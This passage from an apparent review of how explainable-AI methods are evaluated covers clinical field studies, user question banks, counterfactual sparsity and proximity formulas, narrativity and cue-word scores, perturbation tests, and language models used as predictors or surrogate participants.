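In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the developers of a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Cerebral palsy is a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. Specialists also judge the risk by watching how the child moves, and usually cannot make a confident diagnosis before the age of one or two. Over 18 months, the researchers held eight interviews with the developers and sat in on ten of their meetings. One researcher also observed the clinicians for 73 hours.

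The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. So the developers showed three clinicians predictions for real infants, without explanations, and waited for questions. To limit any effect on treatment, they showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided what to do next.

The model put the first infant's risk at 1%, and the clinicians agreed and asked nothing. The second prediction was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about this infant and had planned another examination. One of them, called Hanne in the study, asked if she could see what the model had seen in the video. The developers concluded that she wanted to compare the model's prediction with her own judgement. They then watched the three clinicians disagree about an infant. The one who saw signs of cerebral palsy replayed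 the same ten seconds, pointing at the screen, until the other two saw them as well, and nobody described the signs in words.

To solve this, the developers added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. For the third infant, the overall predicted risk was 8%, but the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds, noticed a clenched fist, and explained that without other signs this was usually a coincidence. The clinicians seriously disagreed with the model only about the eighth infant, whose risk they considered low and the model estimated at 76%. Hanne wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and scored the infant's movements on a standard assessment. The infant did not score very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but wanted to monitor the infant more closely.

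The developers had expected to need SHAP, LIME or something similar, but the clinicians did not ask how the model worked. Sporsem and colleagues say the graph met an *evaluative requirement*. Such a requirement specifies what evidence a system must show, and what users must be able to do with it, so that they can form, test and revise their own hypotheses by comparing the system's output with their assessment. The idea draws on a 2023 proposal by Tim Miller that AI systems should offer evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one and defending it.

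The graph shows when the model's estimate rose, but not why. The clinicians found a clenched fist in a stretch the model had flagged, but the model may have been responding to something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn that users may project their own reasoning onto the system and assume they have missed something whenever it disagrees. Clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) found explanations most helpful for trust when the highlighted features matched their clinical knowledge, which is a test of plausibility.

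Researchers could investigate this with archived videos by showing some clinicians the real graph and others a graph with randomly placed peaks. If both groups found convincing signs at the peaks equally often, the graph would draw clinicians' attention to parts of the video without giving them a reason to believe the model.

The order of events may also have mattered. These clinicians had already made up their minds, so they naturally compared judgements. Someone who saw "76%" first might never form an independent view. The infants were also too young for a confident diagnosis, so the clinicians' reactions cannot show whether the graph led to better decisions.

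### The questions users ask

Developers who cannot spend months in a clinic can collect users' questions instead. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020; Sarah Miller, not Tim) interviewed 20 people who designed AI products at IBM. They prepared a "question bank" with nine categories of questions that existing explanation methods could address. Here are the categories applied to the loan.

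| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | What records did the model learn from? |
| Output | What should I do with a figure of 72%? |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? |
| How | What does the model take into account in general? |
| Why | Why did this applicant get 72%? |
| Why not | Why didn't the model approve her? |
| What if | What would it say if she borrowed less? |
| How to be that | What would she have to change to be approved? |
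| How to still be this | How much more could she earn and still be refused? |

The designers often ranked "why" questions highest and said that users asked them after a surprise. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance lowest, partly because users struggle to act on an accuracy figure. What-if questions and the two "how to be" categories also ranked low, and only three of the users' questions concerned them. Yet counterfactual explanations did fairly well in the experiments on house prices and drink-driving. Liao and colleagues point out that demand may change once people know a kind of explanation exists, so the number of people who ask for it is a poor measure of its usefulness.

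The question bank could be used to measure coverage, the share of users' real questions that an explanation answers. Of 170 questions in the interviews, 124 fitted a category. Another 22 were too specific to one product to count, and the remaining 24 were about topics such as how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and other people's experiences with it. The categories therefore covered 84% of the questions that counted (124 of 148), but this doesn't show that explanations answered them. One designer complained that LIME could identify a boot cut as a reason for poor sales but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would sell better.

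A coverage metric should also give more weight to questions that affect what the user does next. A designer of supply-chain software explained that users need to know why a delivery will be late, because a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem but they can do nothing about the weather.

These were designers' reports of what users ask, all from one company, and they predate today's chatbots. In a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), nine doctors and research nurses supplied questions themselves. The Norwegian clinicians' silence doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two groups had different tasks, and it is probably easier to say what you would ask about a system than to specify an explanation for it. At least one participant in the follow-up had also worked extensively with AI systems.

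Which explanations people say they want also depends on the options they see. The 32 clinicians in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) compared several kinds of explanation and strongly preferred written reasons, which nobody in the Norwegian clinic had requested.

### What colleagues know

Some questions about a model's advice can't be answered from the model alone. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) explored this in *Expanding Explainability* by asking 29 people, eight of them salespeople, to set a price for a client using an invented sales tool. Participants first saw the AI's recommendation of $100 and the factors behind it. They then saw what three colleagues had done with earlier recommendations, including each colleague's name and role, the date, the outcome and a comment giving reasons. One colleague, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer.

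After reading the notes, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. But the scenario had no correct price, and no comparison group made a second estimate without the notes. People may have copied the director. One security analyst said that if a colleague has done the same thing, "it distributes the risk", so confidence could rise simply because people expect to share the blame. Ehsan and colleagues describe their findings as formative, not evaluative.

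The interviews are stronger evidence that this information matters. Participants said that no model would know about a client's allegiances or internal budget, and that colleagues' notes would reveal what the organisation permits and whom to ask. From such notes, a loan officer might learn that three colleagues had overruled the model for seasonal workers because the form records only last month's income. A note like this can add information about the applicant, whereas Guo and colleagues proved that an explanation computed from the application and the output adds none.

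Such a note does not describe how the model reached its output, so a faithfulness score cannot apply to it. Ehsan and colleagues suggest displaying the technical and social parts separately, and metrics should keep them separate too. A researcher could score the notes by whether they help officers recognise cases that the model handles badly. Participants worried about surveillance, groupthink and whether busy people would write the notes.

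Other workplace research finds that time and responsibility also matter. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes explaining AI as teamwork that organisations have to allow time for. Clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* said that charts of feature attributions could be confusing and slow to read in a fast-paced setting. According to *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers' concerns about explanation vary with how authority and accountability are divided between them and the AI system. A loan officer who must sign off each refusal needs a different explanation from one who only passes on the model's decision.

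### Scoring an exchange

A colleague can also respond to questions. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explanation as a Social Practice* that explainer and recipient build an explanation together. The explainer watches for signs of understanding (monitoring) and gives temporary help with what the recipient can't quite manage alone (scaffolding). The recipient steers the process with questions and reactions, so what needs explaining can change. The explainer checks understanding throughout, whereas Walton's model of dialogue tests it at the end.

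Rohlfing and colleagues express this with three quantities that change over time, given here in simplified notation:

- *C*(*t*) is what the recipient understands at time *t*.
- *M*(*t*) is what the explainer thinks the recipient understands.
- *G*(*t*) is what the explainer wants the recipient to understand.

Explainers cannot observe *C* directly, so they act on the difference between *G* and *M*. How to calculate that difference is an open question, but one simple method could be to count facts. Suppose the bank's chatbot is meant to teach the applicant three facts: loans are limited to a third of income, savings don't count, and she could borrow £10,000. It tells her the limit and the amount, and records that she knows both. A short quiz shows that she has grasped only the limit, so she has two facts left to learn, and the chatbot has overestimated her knowledge by one. When she asks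 whether her savings would help, it tells her they wouldn't and explains the amount again. She now knows all three facts, and the chatbot's estimate is right.

A metric that scores only the first message would give the same result whether or not this misunderstanding was ever discovered. A metric that covers the whole exchange would record what she misunderstood, whether the chatbot noticed, who raised the point and how long it took to clear up. It would also record a change of goal, for example if she turned out to be asking why her neighbour got a loan.

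Some evidence suggests that monitoring matters. Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could, although the task was not explanation. Measuring it is harder, because frequent quizzes would turn the conversation into a lesson. Without quizzes, researchers must rely on signals such as "I see", which people may give because they feel pressure to show they have understood. Counting questions is not a simple solution either, since students in another study asked a robot more questions than they asked a human teacher.

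### What usage logs can show

Software can record some of users' behaviour without interrupting them. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 user studies and concluded that researchers should separate people's engagement with an explanation from its results, because the two often diverge. Even as evidence of engagement, each recorded behaviour can be interpreted in more than one way.

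| What the log shows | Favourable reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| The officer opened the explanation | They wanted the reasons | The button was prominent |
| They never opened it | They had no use for it | They were busy or couldn't find it |
| They kept it open for two minutes | They read it carefully | They were confused or on the phone |
| They looked at it for a long time | It held their attention | It was hard to read |
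| They clicked for more detail | They were exploring | They were lost |
| They asked a follow-up question | They were interested | The explanation left something out |
| They overruled the model | The explanation exposed a mistake | They distrusted the model anyway |

How often people open an explanation depends on the interface. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), 7 of 16 users of a tutoring system opened an explanation they had to request. When the system displayed the first page automatically, users gave it about as much attention as those who had chosen to open it. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), people ranked explanations as the least used of six features, but the explanations had no controls and were available only through a link on another page.

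Time is also hard to interpret. In Truss and colleagues' study of chart explanations, adding text raised the median time on a page from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, not a significant change. In a second sample of 63 people, it raised the median by 80% to 158%, depending on the chart. Truss and colleagues do not treat these times as a measure of mental effort, because they include the time people spent entering their ratings. An eye-tracker, like the one in *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), can show whether someone was looking at the explanation, but not whether they understood it.

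*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs with a test of understanding. Seventy HR employees and job seekers used a dashboard to look for bias in a system that recommends vacancies. Their recorded interactions with the dashboard predicted neither their test scores nor how well they felt they understood it. Time on the task did predict whether they identified the most disadvantaged group, so logs have some value. However, this was a paid online study, not ordinary work.

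A bank could learn more from its logs by randomly varying where the explanation appears and by asking a few officers, soon after they open it, why they did. Even so, a log of the Norwegian clinicians' disagreement would have shown only that someone replayed ten seconds of video, while an observer could see that one clinician was persuading two others.

### From a few sites to a testable construct

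The Norwegian study covers one clinic, three clinicians and nine infants. Two of its authors were also informants, and one of them may profit if the system reaches the market, although neither collected or analysed the data. No second group of clinicians used SHAP scores in place of the graph, so the study cannot show which works better. Sporsem and colleagues cite research in radiology by Lebovitz and colleagues, who found that doctors inspected the regions an AI tool had flagged and formed their own judgements. That makes the practice less likely to be peculiar to one hospital, but it is weak evidence about loan officers, because they have no video to replay.

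Field studies are better at finding constructs that laboratory tasks leave out. Someone guessing the fat content of a meal in an experiment has no colleagues to consult, no patients waiting and no responsibility for the result. Hanne told the researchers that she would be accountable for the final decision, and that the graph let her judge whether to trust the prediction in each case. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which researchers interviewed nurses and directly observed what needed explaining during care.

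Once researchers have found such a construct, they can design a larger test for it. To test how well clinicians can check a prediction against their own judgement, researchers could give them archived videos of children whose diagnosis is now known, along with model predictions that include some wrong ones. They could then count how often clinicians with and without the graph correctly overrule the model.

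## Formulas that score the explanation itself

Field studies take months, which is too long for a developer who adjusts an explanation method every week. If a criterion is written as a formula, a program can score thousands of explanations in minutes. Some of these formulas come from research on how people explain things. Their designers start from a finding, choose something in the explanation that a program can count, and treat the count as a measure of quality, though part of the finding can get lost at each step.

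### Few changes and small changes

Two common scores for counterfactual explanations are sparsity, the number of features the counterfactual changes, and proximity, how far it changes them. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) presents both as expectations a human decision-maker might have. Sparsity corresponds to the claim that good explanations cite few causes, and proximity to the claim that people compare what happened with a close alternative.

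Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, give the formulas. For an original input *x* and a counterfactual *x*′:

sparsity = Σ **1**(*x*ᵢ ≠ *x*′ᵢ)

proximity = (Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The sums run over all the features. The symbol **1** equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. Proximity is the sum of the sizes of the changes when *p* = 1 and the straight-line distance when *p* = 2. Lower is better for both scores.

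Suppose again that the bank lends up to a third of an applicant's income to anyone who has never missed a payment. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and wants £15,000. Researchers usually rescale changes before adding them together, for instance by dividing each change by the range of its feature. If the bank's applicants earn between £10,000 and £110,000 and ask for between £5,000 and £25,000, a £15,000 change in income counts as 0.15 and a £5,000 change in the loan as 0.25.

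| Counterfactual | Sparsity | Proximity in pounds (*p* = 1) | Rescaled (*p* = 1) | Rescaled (*p* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £45,000 | 1 | 15,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Loan of £10,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Income of £39,000 and loan of £13,000 | 2 | 11,000 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Sparsity ranks the higher income and the smaller loan equally. The three versions of proximity each rank a different counterfactual first. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes more generally that some methods minimise the set of changed features and others the total shift, and that the choice of distance can change the explanation.

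Sparsity would also give incomes of £45,000 and £90,000 the same score. *NICE* (2021) reports the criticism that this makes it a very rough measure of distance. On proximity, *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package, warns that a very close counterfactual may not reach the desired prediction. An income of £44,000 is closer than £45,000, but the bank would still refuse her.

Some versions of proximity are further from the ordinary meaning of the word. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) rescales each feature to a 0–1 range and uses a weighted cosine distance, which depends on the ratio between the features and not on their size. On the ranges above, our applicant is at 0.2 for income and 0.5 for the loan. Someone who earns £50,000 and wants £25,000 is at 0.4 and 1.0. The ratio is the same,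 so if the two applicants differ in nothing else, the distance between them is zero.

Papers also disagree about whether a higher score is better. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines sparsity as the average share of features that stay the same, so higher is better. A sparsity of 1 then means that no features changed, while in Liedeker and colleagues' version it means that one did. The share also depends on how many facts the application form asks for. Changing two facts out of four leaves 50% unchanged and changing two out of twenty leaves 90%, although the applicant has to change the same number of facts. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* therefore describes a plain count of changed features as easier to understand.

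### What the distance leaves out

In Kahneman and Tversky's story of Mr Jones, participants imagined undoing whatever had been unusual that day. A distance between two rows of data does not capture this idea of a close alternative. If our applicant had planned to borrow £10,000 and added £5,000 at the last minute, she would probably think first of the smaller loan, whichever distance formula the bank used.

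The formulas also don't measure how hard a change would be to make. Researchers partly correct this with an actionability score, the share of counterfactuals that meet a list of constraints, such as not changing age or sex. The constraints exclude impossible changes, but they don't account for how much harder some possible changes are than others. For example, a loan applicant could ask for a smaller loan today but might need years to earn another £15,000.

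The case for sparsity assumes that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, which experiments support for alien diseases but not for everyday explanations. *NICE* says only that others often claim sparser explanations are better. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb that a counterfactual should change at most two features. Even if people do want few causes, a sparsity metric would count one new job as two changes if it affected both a person's income and their time with their employer.

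Adding more scores does not settle which counterfactual is best. Liedeker and colleagues calculate seven. One of them, completeness, takes the total SHAP score of the most important features and measures the share that belongs to features the counterfactual changes. SHAP gave 26 points to the applicant's income and 24 to the size of her loan, so a counterfactual that changed only her income would score 26/50, or 52%, and one that changed both would score 100%. Completeness therefore favours the counterfactual that sparsity ranks last. Another of the seven, diversity, measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another, so it is undefined when only one feature changes. In other work, as Dembinsky and colleagues describe, diversity means variety among the counterfactuals offered to one person. Liedeker and colleagues found that their seven scores generally matched people's ratings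 only weakly.

Many methods also search for counterfactuals by minimising a distance. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that scoring the results with the same distance is circular. They cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target may stop being a good measure. If one method minimises the rescaled distance with *p* = 1 and a rival minimises it with *p* = 2, a developer can make either method score better by choosing the matching column of the table.

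Researchers have also turned the preference for few causes into scores for other kinds of explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications that propose ways to measure an explanation's size. For attributions, a program can count the features above some threshold or calculate how evenly the scores are spread. For text, it can count words or sentences. Some researchers use file size in bytes, because simpler explanations compress better. These measures are usually justified on the grounds that people can take in only so much at once, but a designer can't tell from this where the limit lies or whether bytes are a sensible way to measure it.

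### Counting greetings

Most of Miller's findings concern the interaction between two people, which is harder to express as a distance. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, tried to measure them in the text of an explanation. They imagined a passenger in a self-driving car asking why the car's vision model had classified the scene as, say, a parking lot. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered using a table of how much each kind of object had mattered, which the researchers had calculated by removing the object and rerunning the vision model. In one scene, removing the cars cut the probability of "parking lot" from 52% to 17%.

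They then assessed answers from 42 scenarios on four characteristics taken from Miller's survey.

| Characteristic | Finding about people | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Social | People fit an explanation to the person asking | Greetings, offers of help, good wishes, pronouns, positive tone |
| Causal | People look for causes | Words such as "because", "if" and "influence" |
| Selective | People choose a few causes from many | Which causes the answer cited and in what order, plus length and jargon |
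| Contrastive | People explain why this happened rather than that | Words such as "different", "while" and "whereas" |

The greeting count is a poor measure of whether an answer suits the passenger. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze had told the models to use friendly language and given them a sample conversation in which the assistant opened with "Hey there!" and ended with "Enjoy the ride!" Their word lists include "hey" and "enjoy", so a high count mainly shows that the models followed the instructions and copied the sample. A bank could also raise its score by starting every refusal with "Hello", without explaining the decision any better.

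The contrast count has a similar problem. In one conversation, the passenger asked how a parking lot differed from an industrial area. GPT-4 replied that they differed mainly in buildings and poles, and then mentioned driveways. According to the table, poles had an importance of 3 for the parking lot and 4 for the industrial area, while driveways had 0 and 10. The answer put a trivial difference ahead of the largest one, but still counted as contrastive because it contained "compared to".

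An explanation can also give a cause and a contrast without using any word from either list, as in "You earn £30,000 and needed £45,000." The sentence "While both applications are different, the bank considered both" contains three of the contrast terms but explains nothing. Cue words are easy to count because they don't depend on what the sentence is about, but this also means that counting them cannot show whether the sentence answers the question.

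The assessment of selection was better, because the researchers compared each answer with the importance table. GPT-4 fully met their standard for the number of causes in 32 of the 42 scenarios, and GPT-3.5 did so in 10. GPT-3.5 also twice cited features that weren't in the table. To assess simplicity, the researchers again used counts. GPT-4 cited a median of two causes and GPT-3.5 cited three, but their answers were almost equally long (44 and 45 tokens) and contained about the same proportion of jargon (1.57% and 1.62%). Tekkesinoglu and Kunze call GPT-4's explanations simpler based on these three measures, although only the number of causes differed noticeably.

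As well as using counts, the researchers read the answers and found that contrasts varied a lot in quality and that causal wording was not always accurate. They suggest that too much politeness could annoy people and recommend studies with human participants.

### Scoring a story

Mateusz Cedro and David Martens criticise this approach in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* because it detects cue words rather than the structure of an explanation. They distinguish a description, which lists the features that mattered, from a narrative, which connects them to explain why the model made its prediction. They draw on linguistics, psychology and philosophers such as Salmon to argue that narratives have a continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary, and they propose seven formulas to measure these four properties.

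All seven use perplexity, which measures how hard a language model finds it to predict a text. A perplexity of 15 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely options. The Continuous Structure Rate is the proportion by which perplexity rises when a program shuffles the sentences:

Continuous Structure Rate = (PPL of shuffled text − PPL of original text) / PPL of original text

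The idea is that each sentence of a story depends on the ones before it, while the items in a list can come in any order. Cedro and Martens illustrate this with a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow €3,632 for a car. A model has classified her as a good credit risk. In the narrative explanation, the loan amount counts against her, but her age and other facts outweigh it. Shuffling the narrative raises its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, for a score of 7.79/15.10, or 0.52. Shuffling a list of the same five features raises its perplexity from 4.65 to 6.49, for a score of 1.84/4.65, or 0.40.

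The gap is smaller than one might expect, perhaps because the list numbers its items. A sentence about the "fourth most important feature" is surprising when it comes before one about the second, even though each can be understood without the other. The figures also come from a single random shuffle of each text.

Five of the other formulas use a quantity called *r*. A program adds the sentences one at a time, measures the perplexity of the text so far, and fits the curve

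*y*(*x*) = *A* · *rˣ* + *C*

where *x* is the number of sentences and *C* is the level at which perplexity settles. The value of *r* lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that the text becomes predictable faster. Cedro and Martens expect this of a coherent story, but repetition has the same effect. In the example, *r* is 0.15 for the narrative and 0.13 for the list. To correct for this, each formula divides *r* by the square of something they expect more of in narratives, such as the share of words that are verbs.

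For cause and effect, that quantity is the number of causal markers divided by the number of words:

cause-effect score = *r* / (markers / words)²

The markers are 19 words and phrases, including "because", "therefore", "since" and "due to". A lower score is better. The narrative has a ratio of 0.026 and scores about 223. The list has no markers, so its score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Cedro and Martens regard this as informative, because a text without causal markers doesn't explain causes.

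That inference is too strong. The narrative says "pushes the decision toward bad credit risk", which is plainly a causal claim but earns no credit because "pushes" is not a marker. "In turn" is on the list, but the narrative uses it only to introduce the next features. Cedro and Martens state that the narrative contains one marker, "as a result", but "therefore" appears as well, and their ratio of 0.026 fits three markers in about 117 words. Because of the squaring, the score would be nine times worse with only one marker.

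### The benchmark

Cedro and Martens tested the formulas on explanations of 30 cases from each of six data sets, which covered credit, criminal risk, diabetes, strokes, football and student performance. Seven methods generated the explanations from the same SHAP scores, two by filling in a template and five by using GPT-4.1. Cedro and Martens report that the formulas separate narratives from descriptions more reliably than standard measures of text, such as perplexity alone or the variety of words.

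Much of that separation comes from how Cedro and Martens handled short texts. One template method and one of the GPT-4.1 methods write a single sentence. A program cannot shuffle a single sentence or fit a curve to it, so six of the seven formulas give no score. They ranked these methods last wherever a score was missing.

A fairer comparison is between the template that writes several sentences and the four GPT-4.1 methods that also write several. Of the 28 comparisons (seven formulas for each of four methods), two showed a statistically significant difference, both on the formula that combines predictability with varied wording. The standard measures did about as well, with three significant differences in 16 comparisons, although one of these, in perplexity, favoured the template. On the credit data, the template had the best score of all on three of the seven new formulas.

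The evidence that the formulas distinguish lists from stories better than simpler measures do is weak. But these results don't show that the formulas fail to distinguish them, because with only six data sets the test could detect only very large differences, of about 3.7 places in a ranking of seven. The scores also have no obvious cut-off between the two kinds of text. The list in the example scored 0.40 for continuous structure, while the average scores on the credit data ranged from 0.18 for the template to 0.27 for the best GPT-4.1 method.

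Cedro and Martens also wrote four rules for producing narratives and added them to the instructions for two of the methods. They report that the rules significantly improved the continuous structure of the narratives from one method, Explingo. However, the original Explingo writes only one sentence, which automatically put it last. A version that wrote several sentences without the rules did not differ significantly from the version with them, so the improvement may have come from length alone.

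Cedro and Martens acknowledge that no readers took part and suggest user studies of comprehension and decision accuracy. For now, the claim that higher scores help people rests on research on other kinds of text, such as evidence that connecting words can speed up reading and improve comprehension.

### True and false causes get the same credit

"The model refused you because of your income" and "The model refused you because of your age" have the same cause-effect ratio, because they contain the same marker and the same number of words. The ratios are the same even if the model does not use age, which would make the second explanation false. A developer could also improve the score of a false explanation by adding "therefore".

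To demonstrate that standard measures are easy to fool, Cedro and Martens wrote a paragraph with no content, which includes the sentence "Therefore, the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction." It matched or beat the narrative on most of those measures, but it also does well on their own formulas. It has seven causal markers in 64 words, a ratio of 0.109. Since *r* is always below 1, its cause-effect score must be below 1/0.109², or about 84, which is much better than the narrative's 223. Their fluency formula, which divides the squared share of distinct word pairs by the logarithm of perplexity, gives both texts 0.31.

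The benchmark's explanations show the same problem in realistic text. For one loan application, one text stated that the applicant's youth had raised her risk, and another that it had slightly lowered it. They cannot both be true of the same prediction. The second text came from Explingo with the narrative rules, the method with the highest average for continuous structure on the credit data. It ended by saying that the prediction was tipped towards higher risk, although the model had classified the applicant as a good risk.

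Some methods make this kind of error more likely. XAIstories, another method in the benchmark, instructs the language model to suggest why each feature had its effect and to use outside knowledge. SHAP scores don't contain these reasons, so the language model supplies causes from general knowledge about lending, such as a young person's short credit history, and nobody checks whether these causes have anything to do with the credit model.

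Cedro and Martens defend their narrativity scores as measuring something other than faithfulness. Other researchers have already built automatic checks of whether a text agrees with the attribution scores, but these checks do not show whether the text is a list or a narrative, so Cedro and Martens see the two kinds of score as complementary. This is reasonable as long as people read the narrativity scores as measures of style and apply them only to texts that have passed a faithfulness check. But the name "cause-effect" encourages a stronger reading, because a causal style is useful only if the stated causes are real.

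### Removing features and rerunning the model

Checking a text against SHAP scores shows only whether the text agrees with SHAP. To test an explanation against the model itself, researchers most often remove the features that the explanation lists as important and see how the output changes. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications that propose a version of this test, second only to the 119 that propose comparison with a known or human-annotated answer.

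When SHAP explained the applicant's 72% risk of default, the estimate was 42% with only her income known, 40% with only her loan size known, and 22% with neither. Suppose the bank's model also receives her age but ignores it. One explanation ranks the features in the order income, loan size, age, and another ranks them age, income, loan size. A program hides the features one at a time, in the order of each ranking and then in reverse, and records the estimate after each step.

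| Ranking in the explanation | Most important hidden first | Least important hidden first |
|---|---|---|
| Income, loan, age | 40%, 22%, 22% (average 28%) | 72%, 42%, 22% (average 45%) |
| Age, income, loan | 72%, 40%, 22% (average 45%) | 42%, 22%, 22% (average 29%) |

If the explanation is right, hiding features from most to least important should make the estimate fall quickly. This tests whether the model needed the top-ranked features. Hiding them in the reverse order should keep the estimate high for as long as possible, which tests whether the top-ranked features are enough to produce the output. The ranking that starts with income does better on both tests. With many features, researchers plot the estimates as a curve and use the area under it as the score. They often compare this score with that of a random ranking.

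Other versions also test the size of the attribution scores. A program changes features at random and checks whether the output changes by as much as their scores predict. A related test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. SHAP passes this test automatically because of how it calculates the scores.

Unlike a count of causal markers, these scores depend on the model's behavior, but they have other problems. To hide a value, a program has to replace it with something else, and Dembinsky and colleagues note that the choice of replacement can significantly affect the result. Setting the applicant's income to zero, like deleting a word from a sentence, may change the output only because the input no longer makes sense. Using the average income instead measures the effect of having this income rather than an average one. Scores can also be misleading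 when features duplicate one another. If the model receives both monthly and yearly income, hiding either one may change nothing, and a correct explanation that ranks yearly income first would then score badly.

Perturbation tests are also hard to apply to written explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues identified 41 groups of metrics and found that researchers had used only two of them on explanations in natural language. Someone first has to extract the features from the text, along with their order or direction. The bank could then rerun the model with a higher age to check the claim that the applicant's youth raised her risk. But if the text adds that young people have short credit histories, and the model doesn't take the length of a credit history as an input, the bank can't test that claim by changing an input.

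## AI models as substitutes for human participants

Perturbation tests work badly on explanations in ordinary language, but forward simulation works on any text. Human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used AI models to make about 400,000 pairs of predictions, while the human part of a similar study from January 2026 relied on 28 volunteers.

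Researchers use language models in two roles that need different evidence. A *predictor* reads an explanation of another model's output and forecasts what that model will do next. Researchers can check the forecast by running the explained model, so a predictor need not resemble a person. A *surrogate participant* imitates a person in an experiment, and its answers are useful only if people would respond similarly. A bank could use a predictor to find out how much its explanations reveal about its lending model, and a surrogate to guess which explanation its loan officers would make the best use of.

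### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted forward simulation to free-text explanations. They measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to other questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and gives as its explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says that penguins can't fly, its answer is correct, but its explanation misled the reader about how it would answer.

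The test has three steps.

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions.
2. A reader decides what answer the explanation implies for each question, and discards any question for which it implies none.
3. The researchers put the remaining questions to the original model and compare its answers with the reader's.

*Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the two answers match. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to a more varied set. Suppose the reader can infer answers to six of ten questions, and the model gives five of those answers. Precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the six questions have an average similarity of 0.7, generality is 0.3.

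Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete, but the results still matter for the design of metrics. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 80%. When the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so precision does detect very bad explanations. Its correlation with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was was only about 0.02. Different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings does not explain the result.

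Chen and colleagues used human readers for the yes-or-no task, but used GPT-4 as the reader for a second task, in which a model chose the better of two replies to a post. They justified this by measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, both on the yes-or-no questions (0.49 versus 0.50) and on the second task (0.30 versus 0.27). However, people agreed so little on the second task that matching them is a low standard.

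### Explanations of open-ended answers

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of medical advice, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into small units, such as "the key event" or "quotes". If a new article contained all the units, the researchers measured precision as the share of them that also appeared in the model's summary.

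For news summaries, human annotators found a precision of 0.81 when the model explained its approach first and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. For medical suggestions, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. Some of the gap between the two tasks may come from the procedure, because GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case, it recorded "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation had offered it as a cause. Limpijankit and colleagues argue that the procedure can detect consistent behaviour, because precision rose to 1.00 when they gave the model its earlier explanation to follow.

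Low precision may also reflect sensible behaviour. Someone with chest pain during exercise might get advice to warm up properly. If they add that they have started taking a caffeine supplement, a good adviser will give a different answer, even though every symptom in the original explanation is still present.

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people predict the summaries, but they did not measure how well people could predict them without explanations. Nearly any summary of a news article mentions the key event, so an explanation that included this would score well even though readers already expected it. The human annotators also only checked whether items appeared in a text, and made no predictions themselves. GPT-4 Turbo's good agreement with them (an average kappa of 0.61 for news and 0.65 for medicine) therefore shows that it can check a text as people do,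 but does not show that it can stand in for them in making predictions.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supplies the missing comparison. As in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, a predictor forecasts the model's answer to an altered question, once without the explanation of the original answer and once with it. The score, called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

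NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here is an invented example in which a predictor forecasts 100 decisions by each of two lending models.
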